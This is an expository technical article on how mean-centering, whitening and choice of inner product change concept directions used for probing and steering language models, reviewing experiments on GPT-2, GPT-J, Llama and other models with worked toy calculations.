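# Mean-centering and whitened inner products for concept directions in probing and steering

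## What means, covariances and inner products do to concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Many concepts, such as the language of a passage or the gender of the person described, seem to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Researchers call this idea the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the phrase by December 2025, only five of them from 2022 or earlier. They also list exceptions, such as models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

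Whether two concept directions look similar, opposed or unrelated depends on where the origin is and how lengths and angles are measured, and it is easy to choose both without noticing. Mean-centering moves the origin by subtracting an average. Whitening changes how lengths and angles are measured by dividing out the spread of the data. Each takes a line or two of code, and each can make two directions that looked nearly identical look opposed or unrelated.

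### Activations, probes and steering vectors

An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer and one token position. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, researchers usually take it from the residual stream, the running sum that the layers read from and write to. The final-layer activation from which the model predicts the next token is the context embedding, λ. The model also stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. The dot product λᵀγ(y) is that token's logit, and the softmax formula turns logits into probabilities:

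P(y | λ) = exp(λᵀγ(y)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the sum of exp(λᵀγ(y′)) over all tokens y′. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it cancels whenever one compares two tokens. The logarithm of P("queen") / P("king") is therefore just λᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")). A difference between two unembedding vectors is a ready-made test for gender. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, built their theory on pairs of this kind.

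A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept from an activation x by computing a score wᵀx + c, where the weight vector w is the probe direction. In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its output. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) added the vector at a single layer and at the last token position. The simplest concept direction is the difference in means, δ, which is the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. People use δ both as a probe direction and as a steering vector.

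The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. It also depends on the origin, so shifting every point by the same amount changes the cosines even though the points keep their positions relative to each other.

The mean and covariance matter for concept directions because activations tend to share a large common offset from zero and to vary far more in some directions than in others, a pattern known as anisotropy. Researchers commonly measure it by the average cosine between randomly chosen activations. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found it in models that process words, single characters and sound. The average cosine was at least 0.2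 at every layer of the speech models they tested, but most of the convolutional image networks they tested showed little anisotropy. The degree also varies among transformers. Jorgensen and colleagues measured substantial anisotropy in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B and much less in two Llama 2 models.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged the activations of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, then averaged those averages to get the common offset. In GPT-2 this offset had length 34.8 at layer 1 and 379.1 at layer 12. The typical distance of a token's average from it grew more slowly, from 26.6 to 114.8. If those deviations were orthogonal to the offset and to one another, the raw cosine between two tokens' averages would be about 0.63 at layer 1 and 0.92 at layer 12, whatever the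 tokens meant. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the typical distance settled at 0.6 to 0.7 times the offset's length.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contribution of each coordinate and found that a small set of "rogue dimensions" dominates it. Adler and colleagues describe such coordinates as nearly constant across inputs. To the extent that they are constant, their values are part of the offset, which subtracting a mean removes.

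### What subtracting a mean does

Imagine a model with only three dimensions, in which the average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories are

(10, 1, 0), (10, −0.5, 0.87) and (10, −0.5, −0.87).

Any two of these vectors have a cosine of about 0.985, because the first coordinate they share, 10, is much larger than the others. From the cosines alone, one might conclude that the model barely distinguishes the genres. Subtracting the vectors' common mean, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −0.5, 0.87) and (0, −0.5, −0.87), and any two of these have a cosine of about −0.5.

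Centering does not change the differences between the genres, because the shared offset cancels. Fantasy minus science fiction is (0, 1.5, −0.87) with or without it. Centering therefore cannot improve a difference in means. It matters when there is only one average and no natural opposite to subtract, as when steering toward fantasy.

Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation in the target dataset as αf + b + v, where f is the direction they want to find, b is an offset common to all activations, and v is the part specific to that example. Averaging over many examples removes v, if it varies independently around zero, and leaves αf + b. Subtracting a background mean, taken over a broad sample of text, then removes b. The result is still a difference in means, but it uses ordinary text in place of a contrasting dataset. As with any difference in means, other properties that the target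 texts share, such as length or style, do not average out and stay in the vector.

The cosines also depend on which mean is subtracted. If the background mean in the toy example were (9, 0, 0) instead of (10, 0, 0), the three genres would become (1, 1, 0), (1, −0.5, 0.87) and (1, −0.5, −0.87), and the cosines between them would be about 0.25. The same three averages are nearly parallel, mildly similar or opposed, depending on the origin.

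The −0.5 deserves particular suspicion, because arithmetic alone produces it. Take any k vectors and subtract their own mean. The results u₁, …, uₖ add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplying out gives

0 = ‖u₁ + … + uₖ‖² = (sum of all ‖uᵢ‖²) + (sum of uᵢᵀuⱼ over all i ≠ j).

If every uᵢ has the same length r, the first bracket equals kr². The second has k(k−1) terms and equals k(k−1)r² times the average cosine, so the average cosine must be −1/(k−1). That is −0.5 for three vectors, about −0.11 for ten, and −1 for two. Two class averages centered on their midpoint therefore point in opposite directions, whatever the classes are.

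Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves the identity and calls it an accounting identity. The average cosine is −1/(k−1) when the vectors have equal lengths after centering; equal lengths before centering don't guarantee this. When the centered lengths differ, the average inner product is still −1/(k−1) times the average squared length, but the average cosine can differ from −1/(k−1). Abrahao's own earlier work had mistakenly treated an average near −1/(k−1) as a sign of learned structure. Papyan and colleagues (2020) described that structure in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They found that late in classifier training, the centered class averages approach equal lengths and equal angles, the widest separation that centered vectors can have.

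Equal angles between all pairs of vectors are a real finding, but a particular average angle is not. The four vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have an average pairwise cosine of −1/3, and so do the four vectors from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. Every pair in the tetrahedron has that cosine, while the first set has two pairs at −1 and four at 0. Distinguishing such cases requires looking at the spread of the cosines, as Abrahao recommends.

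Mean-centering can make cosines look better without making them a better measurement. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an example from a language model's activations for 169 demographic identities. The activations shared a strong common direction, and the length of their mean vector was 0.950 times their average length. At layer 17, subtracting the mean raised the correlation with survey data from 0.185 to 0.301 when all identities were pooled. But the relevant comparisons were within one type of identity, and there the correlation fell in all three types tested: from 0.455 to 0.375, from 0.490 to 0.454 and from 0.072 to 0.033. Centering probably raised the pooled correlation by separating the types from one another.

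### What whitening does

Centering removes the offset but doesn't change the unequal spread. The covariance matrix Σ describes that spread. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. For example, if Σ = diag(4, 0.25), activations have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. Whitening multiplies centered vectors by Σ^(−1/2), which here is diag(0.5, 2), so each coordinate is measured in standard deviations.

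The vectors (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) have a cosine of 0.88. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The original cosine was high because both vectors have a large entry on an axis where large entries are common. If we instead start with (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal, the same whitening turns them into (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), whose cosine is −0.88.

Whitening enlarges differences along low-variance axes and shrinks them along high-variance ones. This can increase or decrease the angle between two directions, and it does not generally make them orthogonal. You can get the same cosines without transforming the vectors by replacing the ordinary dot product uᵀv with the whitened inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v, both in the numerator and in the lengths.

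Inverting the covariance Σ is error-prone because Σ has to be estimated from data. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so Σ has 295,296 distinct entries. With fewer than 769 examples, the estimate has no variance in some directions and can't be inverted. Even with more examples, the directions with the least variance have the largest relative estimation errors, and the inverse gives them the largest weights. The standard remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, αI, to Σ before inverting it. As α grows, the inner product approaches the ordinary dot product, up to scale, so α controls how much whitening is applied.

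Whitening can enlarge the common offset if the vectors aren't centered first. The covariance measures spread around the mean, so it doesn't depend on the offset. If the common offset of 10 lay along an axis with variance 0.25, whitening the raw vectors would double it to 20. The usual order is therefore to subtract the mean and then whiten. A difference in means doesn't need centering, because the offset has already canceled.

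### Probes are not displacements

A difference in means and a steering vector are both displacements in activation space. A probe direction is a function that maps an activation to a number. Displacements and probe directions are easy to confuse because both are written as lists of the same length, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates.

A change of coordinates generally affects displacements and probes differently. On a hiking map, switching from kilometres to metres turns a walk of 3 into a walk of 3,000, and a slope of 50 metres of climb per kilometre into 0.05 metres of climb per metre. The total climb is 150 metres either way. Similarly, if every activation x becomes Bx, for an invertible matrix B, then a displacement d becomes Bd, but a probe w must become B⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of B applied to w, to give each activation the same score as before.

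Whitening is the case B = Σ^(−1/2). It multiplies displacements by Σ^(−1/2) and probes by Σ^(1/2). The inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v for displacements therefore corresponds to wᵀΣz for probes, which is the covariance between the scores that the probes w and z give across the data. Two probes are orthogonal under this inner product when their scores are uncorrelated.

The mistake can reverse the sign of a cosine. With Σ = diag(4, 0.25), the earlier vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a whitened cosine of −0.88 as displacements but a cosine of +0.88 as probes. The probe cosine is positive because both scores mostly follow the high-variance first coordinate and so rise and fall together.

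The covariance also converts one kind of vector into the other, since Σ⁻¹δ transforms like a probe and Σw transforms like a displacement. Using δ itself as a probe, or w itself as a steering vector, skips this conversion. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls adding a probe vector to a context embedding a "type mismatch", legitimate only where the geometry is Euclidean. Adding tw to an activation, with t positive, still raises the probe's own score by t‖w‖², but how much else changes remains open.

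Unembedding vectors fall on the probe side of this division. Each γ(y) takes a context embedding and returns a number, the logit of y.

### Why the outputs do not fix the angles

There is a deeper reason to doubt ordinary cosines at the end of the network. Park and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that one can replace every unembedding vector γ by Aγ + β and every context embedding λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector. The new logit is

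(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ + β) = λᵀγ + λᵀA⁻¹β.

The extra term adds the same amount to every token's logit, so it cancels in the softmax and the output probabilities do not change.

The angles between unembedding vectors can change even when the logits stay the same. Suppose two tokens have unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the context embedding is (1, 2). The logits are 3 and −1. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by A = diag(0.5, 2) gives (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2), and multiplying the context embedding by the inverse of A gives (2, 1). The logits are still 3 and −1, but the cosine between the unembedding vectors changes from 0 to −0.88. Because the two models always produce the same outputs, we can't use those outputs to determine which cosine is right.

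In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) study how the representations of two models can differ when the models give the same next-token probabilities. Earlier work had shown that the representations differ only by an invertible linear map if the models have equal dimension and if their context embeddings, and the differences between their unembedding vectors, span the whole space. Marconato and colleagues drop both conditions and show that an invertible linear map still connects the parts of the representations that contribute to the logits. Under suitable conditions, if the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, the two are parallel in every equivalent model, though angles between vectors that aren't parallel can change.

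Besides the prediction loss, training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. This penalty does depend on A, because stretching the unembedding vectors changes their lengths, so it may well favor some coordinates over others. But it favors coordinates that keep the weights small, which gives no reason to expect angles to track meaning.

Covariance-based inner products partly avoid the problem. When an invertible linear map transforms the vectors, their covariance changes with them, so uᵀΣ⁻¹v has exactly the same value in equivalent models. This is a good reason to use some covariance, but not any particular one, since each choice of data gives another invariant inner product, and these can differ.

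All of this is exact only for the final softmax layer. Earlier in the network, the normalization steps between layers rule out most choices of A. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Ashkboos and colleagues (2024) explain in *QuaRot* that once the gains are moved into the neighboring weight matrices, one can rotate all the activations without changing the output, because a rotation, unlike a general stretch, preserves length. If the gains stay in place, typically only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates leave the output unchanged, according to Sweeney's *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026). When Sweeney applied permitted reorderings and sign flips to seven models, no output logit moved by more than about 0.0001, while forbidden sign flips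 in GPT-2 shifted the logits by as much as 105.8.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, an older scheme that also subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates from each coordinate. The literature calls this mean-centering too, but it is different from subtracting an average over examples. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the tighter restriction on rotations to LayerNorm's subtraction, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, because a general rotation would move that direction.

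Rotations, reorderings and sign flips all preserve angles, so the known exact symmetries in the middle layers give no reason to distrust ordinary cosines. Any argument for whitening there has to rely on unequal spread and experimental results. Lee and colleagues observe that the softmax theory covers only the last layer, while in experiments probing and steering tend to work best around the middle. In one 28-layer model, the best layer was the 15th.

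### Three covariances

When a paper inverts "the covariance", the term may refer to any of three matrices. The most familiar is the covariance of activations, Σ. It is computed from a layer's activations on some set of text, so it depends on that text. It also depends on whether one pools all examples or measures the spread within each class. For two classes of equal size, the pooled matrix equals the within-class matrix plus δδᵀ/4. The probe Σ⁻¹δ has the same direction with either matrix, but whitened lengths and cosines generally differ.

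The covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary, Cov(γ), can be computed without any text. Each token counts once, so a rare fragment has the same weight as "the", and each model has only one such matrix. We can use its inverse to compare unembedding directions with each other and to convert an unembedding direction into a displacement of the context embedding. Park and colleagues (2023) used this inverse to estimate their causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal.

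The covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current prediction, Cov[γ | λ], weights each token by the probability the model gives it, so the matrix changes with the context. Suppose a vocabulary had three tokens, "king" at (1, 0), "queen" at (−1, 0) and "friend" at (0, 1). The covariance over the vocabulary, with all three tokens weighted equally, is diag(0.67, 0.22). In a context where "king" and "queen" each have probability one half and "friend" has practically none, the covariance is diag(1, 0).

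This last matrix, Cov[γ | λ], describes how a small step changes the output. If λ moves by a small Δ, the average unembedding vector moves by about Cov[γ | λ]Δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is about half of ΔᵀCov[γ | λ]Δ. The covariance itself, rather than its inverse, therefore measures displacements of λ, as expected of a matrix built from probe-side vectors. In the example, it gives a small step along the second axis a size of zero because the step moves hardly any probability between tokens, so the matrix has no inverse. Park and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that this happens often in practice, whenever a prediction concentrates on a few tokens, and they add αI to the matrix before solving for a step.

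## Mean-centered steering of GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2

In 2023, most methods for finding a steering vector needed more than examples of the desired behavior. Activation addition, or ActAdd, subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another, such as "Hate" from "Love", so someone has to choose an opposite. Other methods needed a short description of the behavior, or an auxiliary network that takes a lot of compute to train. Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a method that needs only a dataset, even for targets with no natural opposite, such as fantasy stories. They adapted an idea from Mu and Viswanath, who had improved word vectors in 2018 by subtracting their mean and removing their dominant directions.

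Mean-centered steering averages the model's activations at one layer over all token positions in the target dataset, then does the same for a sample of ordinary training text. It subtracts the second average from the first, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result at the last token position while the model generates text.

### Why the offset stays in an average

In the decomposition αf + b + v, averaging over n examples shrinks the example-specific part v in proportion to 1/√n but leaves the offset b unchanged. A larger dataset therefore gives a better estimate of ᾱf + b, where ᾱ is the average α, but does not separate f from b. In the earlier three-genre example, the fantasy average was (10, 1, 0), so adding it moves the model one unit toward fantasy and ten units along the offset.

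It is less obvious why the extra offset should do harm, since the activation already contains b. A rough calculation suggests one reason. Write the current activation as b + r, where r depends on the context. Adding β times the uncentered average gives

(1 + β)b + r + βᾱf.

GPT-2 and GPT-J normalize the size of an activation before each layer processes it. If b is much longer than everything else, adding an uncentered vector means the activation is divided by about (1 + β)‖b‖ instead of ‖b‖. In the layer's input, both the context and the steering signal then have 1/(1 + β) of the strength they would have with a centered vector, or a third when β = 2. The balance between r and f stays the same, which may be why uncentered vectors still work to some extent.

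Large additions can also degrade the output. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports that additive steering often produced repetitive, incoherent text in experiments on sentiment and political leaning. It suggests that adding an absolute mean, rather than a difference, is especially likely to push activations outside their usual range.

### Genre vectors in GPT-2 XL

For the genre experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 short stories each for fantasy, science fiction and sports. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on each set and ranked the vocabulary by each token's dot product with the resulting vector. This ranking uses the logit lens, which treats a middle-layer vector as if it were a context embedding.

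At layer 29, the uncentered vectors for all three genres had the same top five tokens in the same order: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centering, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical". The science fiction list included "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

The uncentered vectors also contain genre information. A dot product is linear, so each token's score is the sum of a genre part and an offset part. The offset part is the same for all three genres and large enough to determine the tokens' order. Centering therefore doesn't change the gap between the scores of "enchanted" for fantasy and for sports. At layer 40, "enchanted" is sixth in the uncentered fantasy list, behind five tokens like "massive" and "enormous".

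To test steering with these vectors, Jorgensen and colleagues cut the stories in half and had GPT-2 Small continue them for 80 tokens while adding another genre's vector at layer 3 with a coefficient of 60. They then counted word stems that occurred at least twice in one genre's stories and never in the others'. In all three pairings they tried, steering made the target genre's stems more frequent and the original genre's stems less frequent.

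This comparison was between centered steering and no steering, so it shows that the centered vectors work but not that centering made them work. The stem count is also a loose measure of genre. The printed continuations steered from fantasy to science fiction contain a lightsaber, alien races and an infinite galaxy, but none of the five steered from science fiction to sports mentions a sport. They describe battles, deaths and strong feelings. Similarly, the top tokens for the centered sports vector at layer 1 of GPT-2 XL include "clenched", "pounding", "fists" and "roaring". GPT-3.5's sports stories are mostly about determination and roaring crowds, and the vector seems to represent that drama more than the sports themselves.

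The evidence for Llama 2 is a single story, in which a mother recounts that her son came in from kicking a football. In the unsteered 7B model's continuation, the son announces that he will be a professional player. When the fantasy vector is multiplied by three and added at layer 25, the continuation says he has found a magical fairy in the garden.

### Toxicity and sentiment in GPT-2 Small

The toxicity experiment did include an uncentered vector. Jorgensen and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of 95 toxic internet comments and compared five ways of continuing them:

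- no steering;
- ActAdd with "Love" minus "Hate";
- the plain average over 500 loving paragraphs written by GPT-3.5;
- the same average after subtracting the background mean;
- a centered average over non-toxic comments from the Jigsaw dataset, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels.

One pretrained classifier scored the continuations for positive sentiment and another for toxicity. The centered loving vector did best on both measures, ahead of the uncentered version and ActAdd. The non-toxic vector also reduced toxicity but did not raise positive sentiment much.

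The result favors centering, but several details weaken it. Jorgensen and colleagues chose the coefficients that minimized the same toxicity score they then reported. For loving steering, they list one coefficient, 65, and don't give another for the uncentered average. If both vectors used 65, the uncentered one pushed the activations much further, and part of its disadvantage could come from steering too strongly. They also didn't score fluency. In several printed continuations with the loving vector, almost every sentence declares love for someone or something. A sentiment classifier will give this text a high score even though it reads poorly.

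The comparison with ActAdd is even weaker evidence about centering. ActAdd's vector is already a difference, so it has no common offset left to remove. It also came from only two one-word prompts, while the centered vector came from 500 paragraphs. If the centered vector performs better, the obvious explanation is the amount of data.

### Function vectors in GPT-J

The clearest numbers come from a different kind of steering, which uses function vectors. Todd and colleagues found in 2023 that such a vector can make a model carry out a task. The vector is the average of the activations at the final colon of prompts that demonstrate the task, such as "hot:cold, old:" for antonyms. Adding it to a prompt without any examples, such as "simple:", should then make the model answer with an antonym.

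Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted a background mean from such averages in GPT-J-6B. This raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from naming a country's capital and translating English into French. The other four tasks (antonyms, capitalization, past tenses and plurals) improved slightly. The experiment compared centering only with the simpler of Todd and colleagues' two methods, so it doesn't show whether centering beats, or would improve, the more elaborate one.

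Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated the test on GPT-J with the same background text. They built each vector from 100 prompts of ten word pairs, tested it on 1,000 inputs, and averaged over five runs. For each method they report the accuracy at its best layer and coefficient:

| Task | Uncentered average | Centered average |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% |
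| Capitalization | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% |
| Present to past | 69.7% | 83.3% |

The average gain is 14.7 percentage points, close to the 16.5 points that Jorgensen and colleagues found at layer 15. Each vector used its own best coefficient from a grid between 0.5 and 5, so a badly chosen coefficient can't explain the gain. Picking the best setting after seeing the results inflates the accuracies somewhat, but it does so in both columns. Postmus and Abreu's own method, which multiplies activations by a matrix built from their second moments, gained only 1.3 points from centering.

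In the original experiment, mean-centering raised GPT-J's average accuracy at most layers but not all. Jorgensen and colleagues had expected it to help most where anisotropy was strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not seem to predict how much it helped.

This fits poorly with the explanation that a large useless offset dilutes the signal, but doesn't rule it out. Anisotropy measures how large the offset is over ordinary text. The benefit of centering also depends on how later layers respond to more of the offset, and on whether the background mean matches the offset at the token where the vector is added. A comparison across models would be more informative. Llama 2 has much lower anisotropy than GPT-J, so centering should help it less if the explanation is right, but neither Jorgensen and colleagues nor Postmus and Abreu tested centered function vectors on Llama 2.

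### When subtracting a mean changes the direction

Any common mean cancels from a difference in means, so centering can only matter when a single target average meets a background mean m. Let μ₊ be the average activation of examples with a concept and μ₋ the average of examples without it, so that δ = μ₊ − μ₋. Suppose the background happens to be a mixture of the same two classes, with a share p of examples that have the concept. Then m = pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, and

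μ₊ − m = (1 − p)μ₊ − (1 − p)μ₋ = (1 − p)δ.

The centered average again points in the same direction as the difference in means but is shorter, and with a balanced background it is half as long. Rescaling both vectors to a fixed length, or tuning the coefficient finely enough, gives the same steering from either one.

This case is common in practice. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a heuristic for when matched counterexamples are not available, which subtracts the average over the whole dataset from the average over the examples that show a behavior. If 10% of the examples show the behavior, the result is exactly 0.9 times the difference between their average and the average of the remaining 90%, so it has the same direction as a contrast with the rest of the dataset.

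A broader background gives something else. Let it contain a share p of the target class, a share q of its opposite, and a remaining share s of other text with average μₒ. Since p + q + s = 1,

μ₊ − m = qδ + s(μ₊ − μₒ).

Loving paragraphs and their hateful counterparts are both rare in a general sample of web text, so p and q are close to zero and s is close to 1. The separate term for the contrast with the opposite nearly vanishes. The vector is essentially the difference between the target texts and average web text, in every respect in which they differ.

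In a toy example, activations have one coordinate for warmth and one for flowery style. Loving paragraphs are at (1, 1), hateful paragraphs in the same style are at (−1, 1), and ordinary web text is at (0, 0). Subtracting the hateful mean from the loving mean gives (2, 0), which is pure warmth. Centering the loving mean on web text instead gives (1, 1), and half of its squared length comes from style. If the background were an even mix of loving and hateful paragraphs, its mean would be (0, 1), and centering would give (1, 0), which is also pure warmth.

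The experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-J therefore show only that a centered average usually beats an uncentered one. Whether it matches or beats a difference in means from comparable data remains untested, because Jorgensen and colleagues never computed one. For toxicity, they could have subtracted the average over toxic Jigsaw comments from the average over non-toxic ones, since the comments are labeled and both groups come from the same website and share a style.

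### How the background text changes the vector

For the background dataset, Jorgensen and colleagues used 200 entries from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, each shorter than 500 tokens. This choice had some influence on the genre vectors, whose lowest-ranked tokens include words from web pages. At layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, the lowest-ranked tokens for both the centered fantasy and science fiction vectors included "News", "Reply", "National" and "USD". "Advertisement" also appeared for fantasy and "Reuters" for science fiction. The vectors point away from web text as well as toward their genres. This may be harmless when the aim is to write a story, but it would matter when measuring how similar fantasy and science fiction are, because the shared component raises the cosine between the two vectors.

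The non-toxic vector is more doubtful because most web text is not toxic. If 98% of the background were non-toxic, the mixture formula implies that only 2% of the difference between toxic and non-toxic text would remain after the subtraction. The resulting vector is mostly the difference between Jigsaw comments and web articles. The printed samples of non-toxic comments are short and friendly, with much praise and thanks, so the vector may have lowered toxicity by making GPT-2 sound like a pleasant commenter. Such a vector would still be useful, but it wouldn't be a direction for toxicity.

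For function vectors, the two averages also come from different positions, since the target average covers only final colons and the background mean covers running text. Their difference presumably includes a signal for the end of a list of word pairs, along with the task itself. One could remove that signal by averaging over several tasks' prompts at the final colon and using the result as the background. It is hard to guess whether this would help, because the test prompts contain no examples, and the vector might work partly by signaling that the model is in the middle of such a list.

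### Means over emotions and personas

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 computes the mean over related concepts, which share the target's format and style, instead of over web text. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3.2 3B to respond to 480 everyday events in each of six emotions. For each event, they subtracted the average activation over the six emotions, then averaged the results for each emotion. When they added the resulting vectors to the last token of the user's input at layers 11 to 20, 91.22% of the responses to new events expressed the intended emotion. When they asked for the emotion in the prompt instead, 98.96% did.

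Subtracting the mean event by event gives the same vectors as subtracting one overall mean if all six responses to each event are present, because averaging is linear. The results can differ only where some responses are missing, and Wang and colleagues discarded only about 1% of the responses. The design removes the content of the events by pairing every emotion with the same events. The team did not compare the vectors with uncentered averages or pairwise contrasts, so the success rate shows that this kind of vector works but not how much the centering contributed.

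Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, took the average for each of eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models and subtracted the mean of the other seven. By the mixture formula with p = 1/8, the resulting vector has the same direction as if they had subtracted the mean of all eight, but is 8/7 times as long.

They also tried removing more than a mean. They computed the directions of greatest variance from 12,810 neutral texts and projected the top directions, enough to explain half of the variance, out of the emotion vectors. This improved how well the vectors told emotions apart, but it did not consistently help probes for positive and negative sentiment. They then tested steering with a valence vector, the average of the four positive emotions' vectors minus the average of the four negative ones. Without the projection, this vector moved the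 models' sentiment answers less than the strongest of 50 random vectors did, and with the projection it moved them more. Any common mean cancels from the valence vector, so centering cannot explain either result.

Projection can also replace centering, but not reliably. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) averages activations over nine stories for each emotion, then removes the part of each average that lies in a subspace computed from 40 neutral stories. This removes the common offset only if the offset lies in that subspace. If the subspace comes from decomposing the raw neutral activations, the leading component usually points along their mean, so projecting it out also removes the offset. Standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, so its components describe only variation around the mean, and most of the offset can remain.

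*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts a group mean, in this case over personas. Three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters answered 240 questions while playing 275 roles, from editor to ghost. The Assistant Axis is the average activation in the models' default persona minus the mean of the role vectors. Because the default persona answered the same questions, the content of the questions largely cancels, as the events do in the emotion study.

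Lu and colleagues also subtracted the mean of the role vectors before looking for the main direction of variation among them. Without centering, that direction would mostly have been the offset the vectors share. The direction they found had a cosine above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of each model, and the two directions were about equally effective for steering. They recommend the Assistant Axis for other models, because the main direction of variation among roles may not always separate them from the Assistant.

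### A direct comparison with differences in means

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a common name for steering with a difference in means. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), for example, computes it from the final-token activations of two contrasting datasets. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares CAA with a centered average on 50 concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. The centered vector is the target concept's average minus the grand mean, the unweighted mean of all the class averages. A language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for concept presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

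The grand-mean vector performed best in all three models tested, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The complete method of Xenos and colleagues, which combines the grand mean with a projection based on covariances, beat CAA by 0.36 to 0.47 points. The projection accounts for 0.17 to 0.19 of that, so the grand mean alone added roughly 0.17 to 0.30 points over CAA. This is a large gain on this benchmark, where CAA scored 0.41 on Qwen and 0.48 on Gemma, and unsteered models scored about 0.16.

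This result is consistent with the algebra, in which centering does not change a difference in means, because the two vectors subtract different averages from the same target average. The natural reference for CAA is AxBench's shared set of neutral texts, which contain none of the concepts, while the grand mean is dominated by texts about other concepts. In the experiment, subtracting the broader neutral reference worked less well than subtracting the mean over competing concepts.

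A likely reason is that the concept datasets have something in common that the neutral set lacks. If the neutral average is n, the average for concept t can be written as n + c + dₜ, where c is common to all concept datasets and dₜ is specific to one. CAA gives c + dₜ, because a difference in means removes only the offset that all activations share, and c is shared only by the positive examples. Subtracting the grand mean removes nearly all of c and leaves dₜ minus the average of the other concepts' specific parts. This is the 2023 argument with c in place of b.

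Some of the vectors fit this explanation. In Qwen, the top tokens of the CAA vector for date-related programming were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", which have little to do with dates or code. On Llama, CAA worked best at the lowest nonzero strength for 16 of the 50 concepts, so stronger steering apparently only made the text worse for those concepts.

With only two classes, the advantage must disappear, because the grand mean is the midpoint of the two class means and subtracting it gives δ/2. Xenos and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the classes are truthful and untruthful statements. There the centered vector and the CAA vector have the same direction, so only the projection can account for a difference between their method and CAA. Neither they nor Jorgensen and colleagues compared the original method, which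 uses web text as the background, against a matched opposite.

Having some other concepts in the background seems to matter more than how many there are. Xenos and colleagues tested the complete method on 20 concepts, adding between 0 and 50 further concepts to the neutral set. Adding five to ten produced most of the improvement. The score was 0.811 with 10 further concepts, peaked at 0.814 with 20, and fell with 50. The further concepts changed both the grand mean and the projection, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mean.

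Subtracting a grand mean does not remove irrelevant differences between the target examples and the background. Xenos and colleagues showed this with ten concepts by building datasets in which about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. The cosine between the grand-mean vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, and the vector's steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used the topic labels to remove the topic direction from the vector, the score rose to 0.583.

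## Truth probes with and without the inverse covariance

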